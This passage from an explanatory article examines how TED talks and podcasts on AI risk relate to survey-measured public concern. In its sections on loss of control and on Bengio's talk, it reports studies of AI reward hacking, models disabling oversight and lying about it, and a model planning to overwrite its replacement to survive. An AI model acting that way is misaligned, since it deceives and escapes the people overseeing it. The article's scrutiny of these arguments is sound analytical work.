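# Public Concern About AI and the Influence of Talks, Podcasts and Documentaries

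## What public concern about AI means and how media influence can be measured

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry people report in surveys about what AI does now or may do later. Some of that worry is about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including systems nobody has built yet. Since the mid-2010s, podcasts, documentaries and filmed talks from the conference organisation TED have presented general audiences with the claim that advanced AI could endanger humanity as a whole. Measuring how worried people are requires different evidence from determining whether those presentations worried them.

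Existential risk from AI is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Speakers often connect it with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Near-term harms are harms AI already causes or could soon cause, such as job loss, fraud, bias and disinformation.

### How an AI system could escape control

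Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting its internal settings until its outputs score well on some measure of success, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. This measure is a stand-in for what the engineers want, and it can be a poor one.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an AI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect good racing. Instead, the AI found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, without needing to finish the course.

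Researchers call this mistake goal misspecification. In a game it is funny, and the engineers can switch the program off. Some researchers fear the same mistake in a system that can plan ahead. A system built to collect points can't collect any after it is shut down, so a capable one might treat shutdown as an obstacle, and the same reasoning applies whatever its goal is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, calls this expectation instrumental convergence, meaning that advanced systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including self-preservation. The argument does not require the system to be conscious or to dislike people.

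In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. This would require capable systems, a tendency to use their capabilities against oversight, and people who deploy them where they can do damage. From evidence published before December 2025, the team judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. They also described laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, is less reassuring, reporting that some early signs suggest highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern.

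Experts remain divided. Of the 111 AI specialists who answered Field's survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only about one in ten of those he invited replied, so the percentages are rough estimates of opinion in the field.

Assessing near-term harms requires less extrapolation. Bengio and colleagues say AI-assisted scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, though nobody has good data on how common they are. They found no effect on overall employment, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI. Officials also have to divide their time between the two sets of risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, supports continued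 monitoring but warns that regulators who overestimate the control problem may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure. A survey question about "AI" in general cannot distinguish respondents who fear losing their jobs from those who fear extinction.

### Awareness, likelihood, worry, priority and action

A survey question that names a specific AI risk can still measure different things, such as whether respondents have heard of the risk, think it likely, worry about it, rank it above other problems, or have done anything about it.

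Ruth, an invented survey respondent, is a 58-year-old school cook who has heard of the risk from superintelligence because she watched a documentary about it. She puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century at one in fifty, but she is very worried because she considers that a terrible risk to her grandchildren. When a pollster asks what the government should deal with first, she names hospital waiting lists and rents. She has never written to a politician about AI or given money to a campaign. A headline could accurately count her among the "very concerned", but a politician could tell almost nothing from it about how she will vote.

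Real surveys show similar gaps. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, a British survey published in 2019, showed respondents eight claims about AI and asked separately whether they had heard each one, expected it and felt concerned or excited by it. Five of the claims gave these results:

| What AI might do | Had heard the claim | Thought it likely | Felt concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 45% |
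| Make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 51% |
| Lead us to prefer AI company to human company | 20% | 18% | 51% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 13% |

Half the respondents disliked the idea of people preferring the company of AI, though few had come across it and fewer expected it. More people expected AI weapons than worried about them. Respondents rated themselves on a single scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), so someone who was both very concerned and very excited could not report both. The low response is also a weakness, since only 1,078 of the more than 20,000 people invited from a market-research panel answered.

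Measuring how much priority people give an issue requires a separate question. In *The agenda-setting function of mass media* (1972), a founding study of media influence, McCombs and Shaw asked voters what they were "most concerned about these days" and which two or three things the government should concentrate on. "Concerned" there meant that a voter had included the issue in a short list without being prompted. Asking people how concerned they are about AI doesn't measure priority in this sense, because the question already names AI.

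Writers easily switch from one measure to another. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) takes a question about how concerned people are that AI could threaten human survival and restates the concerned share as the share who believe the risk exists. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether those people think the chance is one in two or, like Ruth, one in fifty.

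People who worry about AI may not act because they see nothing they can do. In the British survey, 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one respondent wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

### Agenda-setting, framing and persuasion

A documentary could change Ruth's answers in different ways, and communication researchers have separate names for them.

Agenda-setting gets people thinking about a subject. McCombs and Shaw first studied it in 1968, comparing the issues voters named with the issues the media emphasised, and concluded that voters apparently learn in direct proportion to that emphasis. McCombs explains in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that newspaper readers infer a topic's importance from its place on the front page and the headline size, and television viewers from its place in the bulletin and the time it gets. If AI joined hospitals and rents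 on Ruth's list, that would be agenda-setting, even if her estimate stayed at one in fifty. A match between coverage and public priorities does not show which came first, because editors also cover what they think readers care about.

Framing shapes how people understand a subject they are already paying attention to. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. One speaker might describe AI risk as a race between companies, which makes competition the cause and suggests regulation as the remedy. Another might describe it as an unsolved engineering problem, which suggests more research. Ruth could be equally worried after either talk but want different things done. Another kind of framing, dilemma framing, presents AI as a choice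 between two bad options.

Persuasion changes whether a person accepts a claim. Ruth would have been persuaded if she had raised her estimate from one in fifty to one in ten, or had stopped believing that engineers could always switch off a dangerous system.

The boundary between agenda-setting and framing is not sharp. Agenda-setting research began with the prominence of issues and expanded to the prominence of an issue's particular attributes, which Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe as a move closer to framing. A talk on AI that dwells on extinction and leaves out fraud does some of both. Podcast listeners usually choose the episode, whereas a newspaper's front page also reaches people who bought the paper for the football.

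### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have six main kinds of evidence about the influence of talks, podcasts and films.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content of presentations | Which claims and frames speakers use | Whether anyone believed them |
| Audience figures | Roughly how far a presentation spread | Who watched, how much of it, and what they thought |
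| Polls | How many people hold a view at one time | Why they hold it |
| Trends over time | Whether opinion moved after a release | Which of several events moved it |
| Pre/post studies | How the same people's answers changed after viewing | Whether the viewing caused the change |
| Randomised experiments | The average effect of a message on those who took part | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it holds for people who choose what to watch |

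Poll results depend on who answers. A probability sample draws people at random from the population, whereas anyone can join an opt-in panel. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Results also depend on the answer options, because many respondents choose a middle answer when one is offered.

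Trends in public concern are also hard to attribute to a film, because much else happens while it is circulating. ChatGPT's release changed even AI researchers' views of progress, according to earlier survey work that Field cites. Pollsters also revise their questions. Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition. Pew later changed the wording but reported the answers as one series.

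Self-selection makes it hard to measure a talk's influence by comparing viewers with non-viewers. People already interested in a subject tend to seek out talks about it, so the two groups differ before they watch anything. In Field's survey, for example, the specialists least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned, and he infers that better communication should begin with those concepts. Learning the concepts may raise concern, but the correlation could also arise because people who are already concerned learn the concepts. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came through a single AI safety fellowship, and people who join such a fellowship presumably cared about the subject beforehand.

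A pre/post study asks the same people the same questions before and after they see or hear a message, which avoids comparing different people. Their answers may still shift because a question made them think or because news broke in between. A randomised experiment addresses this by randomly assigning people to different messages or to none. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences to the message.

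Field combined the two designs by having respondents rate nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and then rate the statements again. Three passages were warnings about advanced technology. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that did not discuss existential risk, so it served as a baseline for changes in ratings that come from answering twice.

Random assignment does not remove demand effects, which are changes in answers that occur because respondents guess what the researchers hope to find. Suppose Ruth watches a film about dangerous machines, then answers the same questions about them that she answered an hour earlier. She can guess how the researchers expect her answers to change. Someone assigned a cookery film gets no such hint, so the difference between the groups reflects both persuasion and respondents' willingness to give the answers they think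 the researchers want. Researchers can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by disguising the purpose of the study, waiting some weeks before asking again, or recording what people do with their own money or time.

### What audiences had read and seen before the talks

Audiences had already thought about intelligent machines before the first widely seen talks on AI risk. Stories about such machines go back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, as the Royal Society noted after workshops in 2017 and 2018. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. In one pair, the hope for a life free of work comes with the fear of becoming redundant. In another, the hope that AI will give us power over others comes with the fear that it will turn against us.

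Newspapers raised fears of both extinction and unemployment as soon as there were electronic computers to write about. Press reports from Alan Turing's day, collected on the Oxford University Press blog (2018), include a warning that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products" and a prediction that machines would make many essential workers redundant. One newspaper called a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

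Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and paid online workers to label over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Coverage rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in the most recent years studied as in the 1980s. One article they quote, from 2009, already describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research because of this fear. Some of the rise therefore came before the talks, so the talks cannot explain all of it.

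The loss-of-control finding rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Because there were so few, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of three workers had applied it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, it was wrong about one time in five. They found a similar upward trend in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, which suggests that the pattern extended beyond one newspaper. But Reddit users are not the general public, and newspaper paragraphs show what editors printed, which may differ from what readers believed. Polls would have been a better measure of public opinion, but Fast and Horvitz noted in 2016 that the polls on AI were recent and had not been repeated over time. This leaves very little data for comparing opinion before and after the earliest talks.

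## What TED speakers have told general audiences about AI risk

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then led Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave one of those early talks, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), in which he warned that a superintelligence might be impossible to contain. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, followed with *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, with *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* (2018). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem since 2001, gave *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, gave *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025). The writer Sam Harris (2016) also spoke about the subject at TED, as did the technologist Tristan Harris in *The Narrow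 Path* (2025).

| Speaker | Date | Length | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Online 27 April 2015 | 16:31 | 4,632,705 (undated count) |
| Russell | Filmed April 2017 | 17:35 | 1,465,832 (undated count) |
| Tegmark | April 2018 | 17:15 | 1,663,696 (June 2026) |
| Yudkowsky | Released 11 July 2023 | 10:32, with questions | – |
| Bengio | Recorded 8 April 2025 | 14:52 | 238,445 on YouTube (June 2025) |

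The undated counts may be years old, and Bengio's count includes only YouTube, as of about two months after his talk, so the table can't show which speaker reached the most people.

### Why a smarter machine might be hard to control

Bostrom began by comparing Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 word-symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Their brains are basically the same kind of organ, and only about 250,000 generations separate them from a common ancestor. Complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so Bostrom inferred that fairly minor changes to the brain took our ancestors from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. He concluded that further changes to whatever does the thinking could have enormous consequences.

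Bostrom then compared brains with computers. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Nerve signals are slow, travelling at 100 metres a second at most, and a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. He and his colleagues had asked leading AI experts when there would be an even chance of machines that could do almost any job as well as an adult. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group, though he added that nobody really knows. He told the audience that "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station", meaning that he expected progress to continue straight past that point.

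The hardware figures are good evidence that a machine could think faster than a person, but they don't show how quickly an AI would get from human level to far beyond it. For that step, Bostrom mostly relied on a picture of a scale of intelligence, with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side.

The remaining steps concern goals. Bostrom treated intelligence as skill at steering the world towards some outcome, whether or not that outcome is worth having. In what he called a cartoon example, a weak AI told to make people smile does something amusing, but a superintelligent one might take over the world and fix electrodes to people's facial muscles. As in the boat-racing game, the mistake is giving the system a goal that doesn't match what people want. Bostrom and Russell both illustrated this with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his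 food did too.

Three speakers also compared people facing superintelligence to animals facing people. Bostrom pointed out that the fate of chimpanzees depends more on us than on them. Russell imagined gorillas regretting that their ancestors had given rise to humans. Tegmark used the West African black rhino, which people drove to extinction because they were smarter and wanted other things, not because they hated rhinos. These comparisons make it plausible that greater intelligence brings power over other species. They are weaker evidence about what an AI would want, because engineers will at least try to design AI to look after people, while nobody designed humans to look after rhinos.

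Bostrom argued that we might not be able to just switch off a superintelligence. Chimpanzees had reasons to stop humanity, he said, but never managed it because people anticipate threats and plan around them. He also doubted that keeping the AI on an isolated computer would contain it, because human hackers already find bugs and talk employees into handing over passwords, and he expected a superintelligence to be better at both.

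He concluded that an AI must be safe even after it escapes, which means it has to share our values. He thought it would be hopeless to write those values down in computer code, so he proposed an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what people value and is motivated to act on it. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could manage this, but he worried that someone might work out how to build superintelligence before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

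### Russell's robot and the off switch

Russell offered a design for the kind of AI Bostrom wanted. To show the danger of a fixed objective, he described a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee. Like a system built only to collect points, the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". It therefore disables its off switch and perhaps tasers the other customers in Starbucks.

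Russell blamed the fixed objective, and proposed three principles to replace it:

1. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, meaning whatever people would want their lives to be like. It has no interest in its own survival.
2. The robot does not know what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them mainly by observing the choices people make.

The second principle protects the off switch, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of helping its owner by 10 points and a 30% chance of harming her by 20. Going ahead regardless is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. If the robot leaves the switch alone, and she stops the plan only when it would harm her, the average rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7. A robot that cares only about her preferences will therefore leave the switch alone. If it were certain the plan was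 good, both options would be worth 10 and the switch would add nothing.

Russell said that the robot's incentive to let itself be switched off depends directly on how uncertain it is. He also said that researchers can prove people are better off with such a robot than without it. He did not show the proof, and the example above depends on the owner judging correctly. If she pressed the switch at random, letting her decide would be worth only half a point, and the robot would do better to ignore her.

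Russell acknowledged that people make mistakes. Lee Sedol, a Go champion who lost to an AI, chose a losing move without wanting to lose, so a robot watching him would need a model of human error to work out what he wanted. When the host, Chris Anderson, asked why engineers couldn't simply make every robot obey its off switch, Russell called that a terrible idea and gave the example of a five-year-old travelling in a self-driving car.

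Anderson also asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that the robot would become more certain only as it became more correct, because its designers would make it interpret the evidence properly. This is the weak point in the proposal, because a robot that became certain of something false would lose its reason to accept correction just when people most needed to correct it.

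Russell thought the hardest part was weighing the preferences of many people against each other. One of his imaginary robots abandons its hungry owner because people in South Sudan need help more. Another finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat for the children. He found the second example reassuring because one such headline would end the domestic robot industry, which gives companies a strong incentive to get their robots' values right. That incentive works for failures customers can see and survive, but it gives less protection against a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

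### Tegmark's rocket

Tegmark asked where people wanted AI to take them. He compared AI to a rocket, which needs power, steering and a destination, and thought almost nobody was discussing the destination.

He explained the power by describing a landscape in which elevation represents how hard a task is for AI and sea level represents what AI can already do. As the water rises, it covers more human jobs, and if it covers everything, AI will match people at all tasks. AI would then do most AI research itself, perhaps much faster than people could.

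On steering, he argued that learning from mistakes has served us well until now, as when people invented the fire extinguisher after fire and the seat belt after the car. But he warned that with nuclear weapons or AI that matches people at everything, the first serious mistake might be the last. When people accused him of scaremongering, he answered that Apollo 11 succeeded because NASA had listed everything that could go wrong. He wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, a fairer division of the wealth AI creates, and much more money for safety research. These proposals came from 23 principles drawn up at a conference in Asilomar, California, and signed by more than 1,000 AI researchers.

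Tegmark considered three possible futures with superintelligence. People could keep it under control like "an enslaved god", but its owners might abuse the power or it might break out. They could let AI replace humanity as a worthy descendant, but the machines might feel nothing, and people who don't want humanity to go extinct deserve a say. He preferred an AI that is free but treats people well because it shares their values. Bostrom had proposed the same remedy, but Tegmark said more about how pleasant success would be and less about how to achieve it.

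He also reported a poll in which most respondents wanted superintelligence built. He did not say who answered it, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion.

### Yudkowsky's six minutes

Yudkowsky spoke without slides and on short notice, having learned on a Friday that TED wanted him. He said he had more or less founded the field of making powerful AI safe, and that he thought he had failed.

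He argues that nobody understands how modern AI systems produce their results, because engineers build them by adjusting huge tables of numbers until performance improves. He expects companies to eventually build something smarter than humanity this way, perhaps after zero to two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In his view, it will not want what people want. He predicts that methods that worked on weaker systems will fail on the first dangerous one, and that everyone will die, leaving no chance to try again.

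Yudkowsky compared the situation to playing Stockfish, a leading chess program, to explain why he couldn't say how the disaster would happen. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, but predicting its moves would require playing as well as it does. The comparison is a reply to people who demand a detailed account, but it assumes that an AI would end up working against people, which is the point in dispute.

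Developers train AI partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. Yudkowsky asserted that this won't produce a system that keeps behaving well once it is smarter than its trainers, but he told the audience he had no time to explain why and directed them to a longer list he had written. He also pointed out that nobody had a real engineering plan for survival. This is a serious criticism of the companies, but it does not establish his prediction that everyone will die.

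He filled in some of the missing steps when he took questions afterwards. Asked why an AI without anger or envy would harm anyone, he said that an AI with almost any goal that has no upper limit could always use more material and energy. It might kill people as a side effect, he said, or to prevent them from building a rival AI. Asked how it would act in the physical world, he suggested that it could be extremely persuasive, or could engineer a virus that makes people easier to persuade.

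He asked for an international coalition to ban large AI training runs. The coalition would track sales of specialised AI chips, monitor every data centre, and be willing to risk a shooting war to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country outside the agreement. He did not expect his proposal to be adopted. When the host asked whether anything was justified to prevent extinction, he said that he had never proposed violence by individuals, that it would not work, and that the task belonged to states.

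### Bengio's evidence from existing systems

Bengio could describe experiments on real systems, whereas earlier speakers had relied mostly on imagined ones. He opened with his young son learning to read from letter blocks, and used the boy's delight to represent the human capability and freedom he feared losing. In January 2023 he tried ChatGPT and realised AI was progressing much faster than he had anticipated. Two months later he signed a letter asking AI companies to wait six months before building their next systems, but none of them paused.

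Bengio's main worry was agency, meaning an AI's ability to plan and act towards goals by itself. He cited a study in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. METR, an organisation that measures this, has since reported faster growth. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

He also described an experiment in which a model read that a new version would replace it. The model's written reasoning contained a plan to overwrite the new version with its own code and weights, the internal settings that training adjusts. Russell's coffee robot had illustrated a similar problem eight years earlier, but this experiment used working software. Because researchers had arranged the situation, the experiment shows that a model can form such a plan, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use.

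Bengio's remedy was "Scientist AI", a system that tries to understand the world and has no goals of its own. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, another talk published that month, Bengio (2025) proposed using such systems to monitor AI agents and act as guardrails. A trustworthy predictor could warn that an agent's next action was dangerous. Bengio also called for regulation, and complained at TED that a sandwich faces more of it than AI does. His proposal depends on companies building Scientist AI and letting it restrain their products, which helps explain why he wanted regulation too.

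### Speakers who worry about something else

Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, opened her talk *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think* (2023) with an email from a stranger who told her that her work would end humanity. She responded in the talk that nobody knows what AI will do in ten or twenty years, but its present effects can be measured.

She had helped create BLOOM, a large language model, and led a study of its environmental impact. Training the model used as much energy as 30 homes use in a year and emitted 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. She admitted that this might not sound like much, but said similar models such as GPT-3 emitted 20 times more. In later work she found that using a large model in place of a smaller, more efficient one produced 14 times more carbon for the same task. Her remedy was CodeCarbon, a program that estimates emissions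 while a model trains, so that developers can choose a cleaner option.

Luccioni also paired other harms with tools. Artists struggled to prove that companies had trained AI on their work without consent, so the organisation Spawning built a search engine for the training data. Three artists used its results as evidence in a lawsuit. A face recognition system misidentified Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and police wrongly accused her of carjacking as a result. Luccioni built a tool for examining similar biases in image generators and found that the generators over-represented white people and men across all 150 professions she tested.

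She concluded that focusing on existential risk is a distraction from this work. Her evidence for present harms is more concrete than anything Bostrom or Yudkowsky offered for future ones. But calling that focus a "distraction" implies that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other, and she gave no evidence for this. Uncertainty about the next twenty years also doesn't show that existential risk is small. Some of her remedies could help with both kinds of risk, and she joked that more transparency might make future models "less likely to kill us, if that's what you're into".

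Other speakers have doubted how capable AI is. Yejin Choi's talk in TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist is titled "Why AI is incredibly smart and shockingly stupid", which suggests a danger closer to incompetence than superintelligence. Tegmark spent one sentence on the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought AI would not match people at everything for hundreds of years, then cited surveys in which most researchers expected it to do so within decades.

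### What happens to an argument in 18 minutes

TED's speakers "give the talk of their lives in 18 minutes (or less)", according to the video description for Russell's talk. Some guests get longer, and the AI playlist includes a 47-minute session with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Most speakers have to cut steps from their arguments to fit the limit, and they tend to cut the technical ones first. Russell mentioned a theorem without stating it, and Bostrom covered several unsolved problems in one sentence. An argument about rhinos fits the time better than one about how training shapes an AI's goals, although the second matters more for judging whether the danger is real.

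With no opponent on stage, speakers also choose which objections to answer. Bostrom responded at length to the objection that people could switch an AI off, but nobody asked him why AI should move quickly from human level to superintelligence. The short question sessions helped, and Anderson's two questions to Russell were among the best objections in any of these talks, but the sessions left no time for a second expert to reply. Ruth, the school cook, could watch Yudkowsky and Luccioni one after the other without hearing either respond to the other's case.

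Speakers are also under pressure to end with something people can do. Yudkowsky said people always ask him at this point what he wants done, and then offered a plan he didn't believe would happen. AI researchers, companies or governments would have to carry out most of the other remedies. Luccioni came closest to giving the audience something to do when she suggested that users choose models they can trust.

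### From mid-century to a few years

The timescales speakers gave shortened over the decade. Bostrom reported that experts' median estimate for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050, and Tegmark spoke of "decades". Yudkowsky said nobody could calculate a date. Bengio had once expected decades or centuries, but by 2025 he thought it might be just a few years. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015), a summary for the institute Tegmark co-founded, made Bostrom's figure more alarming by giving it as the date for superintelligence rather than human-level AI.

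The first three speakers were cheerful about what AI could bring if researchers succeeded, and Russell got laughs throughout. Yudkowsky told his audience that if humanity went ahead, "we are all going to die". Bengio was less fatalistic, but he spoke as someone whose warnings people had ignored.

The remedies TED speakers proposed shifted from research towards slowing or stopping AI. In 2017 Russell raised the possibility of stopping AI development but immediately dismissed it, citing the benefits and his being an AI researcher. By 2023 Bengio had called for a pause, and Yudkowsky was telling a TED audience that a six-month pause would be far too short. Research remained part of the answer, since Bengio's Scientist AI, like Russell's robot, is a technical proposal.

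Some of this change reflects whom TED invited, because Yudkowsky was already pessimistic before his talk. Tegmark's two talks, given five years apart, allow a comparison of the same speaker over time. In the second, *How to Keep AI Under Control*, he said that events had gone even worse than he had warned and that he was surprised governments had still not meaningfully regulated AI companies.

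## How podcasts present AI risk

Before his six-minute TED talk, Yudkowsky had already spoken for hours on podcasts. Sam Harris interviewed him in 2018 on his podcast, Making Sense. In February 2023, five months before TED released the talk, Yudkowsky appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, in the episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, told listeners that they had wanted to do an episode on AI and had accidentally waded into the deep end. Lex Fridman, whose podcast had a broader audience, also interviewed him that year.

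By 2025 the subject had reached general-interest shows. Steven Bartlett, an entrepreneur, interviewed the Nobel prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on his podcast The Diary Of A CEO, in *Godfather of AI* (2025). Three months later he interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a professor of computer science, in *Roman Yampolskiy* (2025), and in December he interviewed Bengio. The podcast later re-released part of the Yampolskiy interview as *Most Replayed Moment* (2026). Yampolskiy also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2025. Harris interviewed Yudkowsky again in Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), this time with Nate Soares, co-author of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

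| Podcast | Guest | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankless | Yudkowsky | 20 February 2023 | 1 h 38 min |
| The Diary Of A CEO | Hinton | 16 June 2025 | 1 h 30 min |
| The Diary Of A CEO | Yampolskiy | 4 September 2025 | 1 h 30 min |
| Making Sense | Yudkowsky and Soares | 16 September 2025 | 36 min free, the rest for subscribers |
| The Diary Of A CEO | Bengio | 18 December 2025 | 1 h 40 min |
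| The Diary Of A CEO | Yampolskiy (excerpt) | 22 May 2026 | 37 min |

A copy of The Diary Of A CEO's YouTube page for the Hinton interview shows about 9.2 million views, but the count is undated. Audio platforms don't generally publish audience figures for single episodes, so there is no reliable list of the AI episodes with the most listeners in 2026.

### Who gets news from podcasts

In August 2025, 54% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had listened to a podcast in the past year. According to Pew's *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*, 32% got news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22% in 2020. The share was 39% among adults under 50 and 18% among those 65 and over. College graduates (38%) were more likely to get news from podcasts than people with no education beyond high school (27%), and men (35%) were more likely to than women (28%). Republicans and Democrats were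 about equally likely to get news this way.

In the United States, 15% of people listen to news podcasts every week, compared with 11% in Norway and 7% in the UK. These figures come from *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting*, by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, and are based on surveys that run to 2024. Fewer than 2% of people across the countries surveyed call podcasts their main source of news. News podcast listeners tend to be younger, more educated and very interested in news, so many of them may have come across AI risk elsewhere.

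Surveys that count all podcasts give much larger numbers. In January 2026, Edison Research surveyed 2,050 Americans aged 12 and over and found that 58% had listened to or watched a podcast in the past month (Net Influencer, *More than half of Americans now listen to podcasts monthly*). This figure may better reflect the potential audience for Bartlett or Rogan, because someone can hear about extinction on an interview show without thinking of it as news. None of these questions were about science or AI, so the results can't show how many people learned about AI risk from a podcast.

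Some podcasters also reach people whom newspapers and broadcasters struggle to reach. According to RTÉ's report on the Reuters Institute's 2025 research, some of the most popular online personalities attract a disproportionate number of young men, right-leaning people and people with little trust in mainstream media. Most of the personalities RTÉ names talk about politics, though, so the audience for AI interviews could be different.

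### Ninety minutes with Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton began his interview with Bartlett by distinguishing the risk that people misuse AI from the risk that AI becomes much smarter than people and decides it doesn't need them. He said he talks mainly about the second because many people doubt it is real.

Geoffrey Hinton acknowledged that nobody knows much about how large the risk from AI is. His friend Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, thinks people will stay in control because they will build AI to be obedient. Eliezer Yudkowsky is confident that it will kill everyone. Hinton called both positions extreme. He said he often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, but that this is "just gut".

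His main technical argument was that digital minds can share what they learn in a way that people can't. When a person explains something, each sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information, and the listener has to work out what to change in their brain. Two copies of the same AI can read different parts of the internet and then average their weights, which gives each copy everything the other has learned in one step. Anyone who has stored the weights can also run the system again on new hardware after the old hardware is destroyed.

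This is a good reason to expect AI to know far more than any person, but it doesn't show what AI would want. Hinton relied on comparisons for that, as the TED speakers had. He said AI today is like a tiger cub, which is safe only if it never wants to kill its owner once it has grown up. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, which happens because evolution has made mothers unable to bear the crying. He did not know whether engineers could build anything similar into AI.

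Bartlett challenged Hinton most effectively on jobs. He pointed out that people expect AI to create new ones, as earlier technologies did. Hinton replied with the example of his niece, who answers complaint letters to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes and now takes five with a chatbot, so she can do the work of five people. He conceded that if healthcare became cheaper, people might just get more of it and doctors might keep their jobs, but thought most jobs were not like that. Bartlett also argued that regulation would drive entrepreneurs to other countries. Hinton accepted that regulation would make it harder to compete with China, but said countries probably don't want to compete by harming their own societies.

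Other claims got much less scrutiny. Hinton said cyberattacks had increased "by about a factor of 12, 1,200%" between 2023 and 2024, probably because of large language models. A twelvefold rise is an increase of 1,100%. More importantly, Bartlett did not ask where the figure came from or how anyone knew that AI was responsible. When Hinton said that one person with a grudge and a little molecular biology could now use AI to create new viruses fairly cheaply, Bartlett wondered whether a government might do it too, but did not ask how much of the laboratory work AI can help with.

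Bartlett raised the objection that people could just turn AI off. Hinton responded with his argument about digital minds. Stored copies would make an AI harder to destroy, but that doesn't explain how the AI would stop people from switching it off, and Bartlett didn't press him on this.

The host also told two second-hand, anonymous stories that listeners could not check. He said a billionaire friend had told him that the head of one of the biggest AI companies privately expects a dystopia and doesn't care about the harm. He also said that another company had gone from just over 7,000 employees to 3,600 and expected AI agents to reduce the number further. Both stories may be true. Hinton took the second as evidence that job losses had already begun.

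Near the end of the conversation, Bartlett asked what an ordinary person should do. That part lasts 81 seconds in The Diary Of A CEO's chapter list and follows an advertising break of nearly two minutes. Hinton thought people could do little beyond pressing governments to make the big companies work on safety, and he compared individual efforts to sorting plastic bags to stop climate change. For a career, he recommended training as a plumber.

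### What length and a familiar host can change

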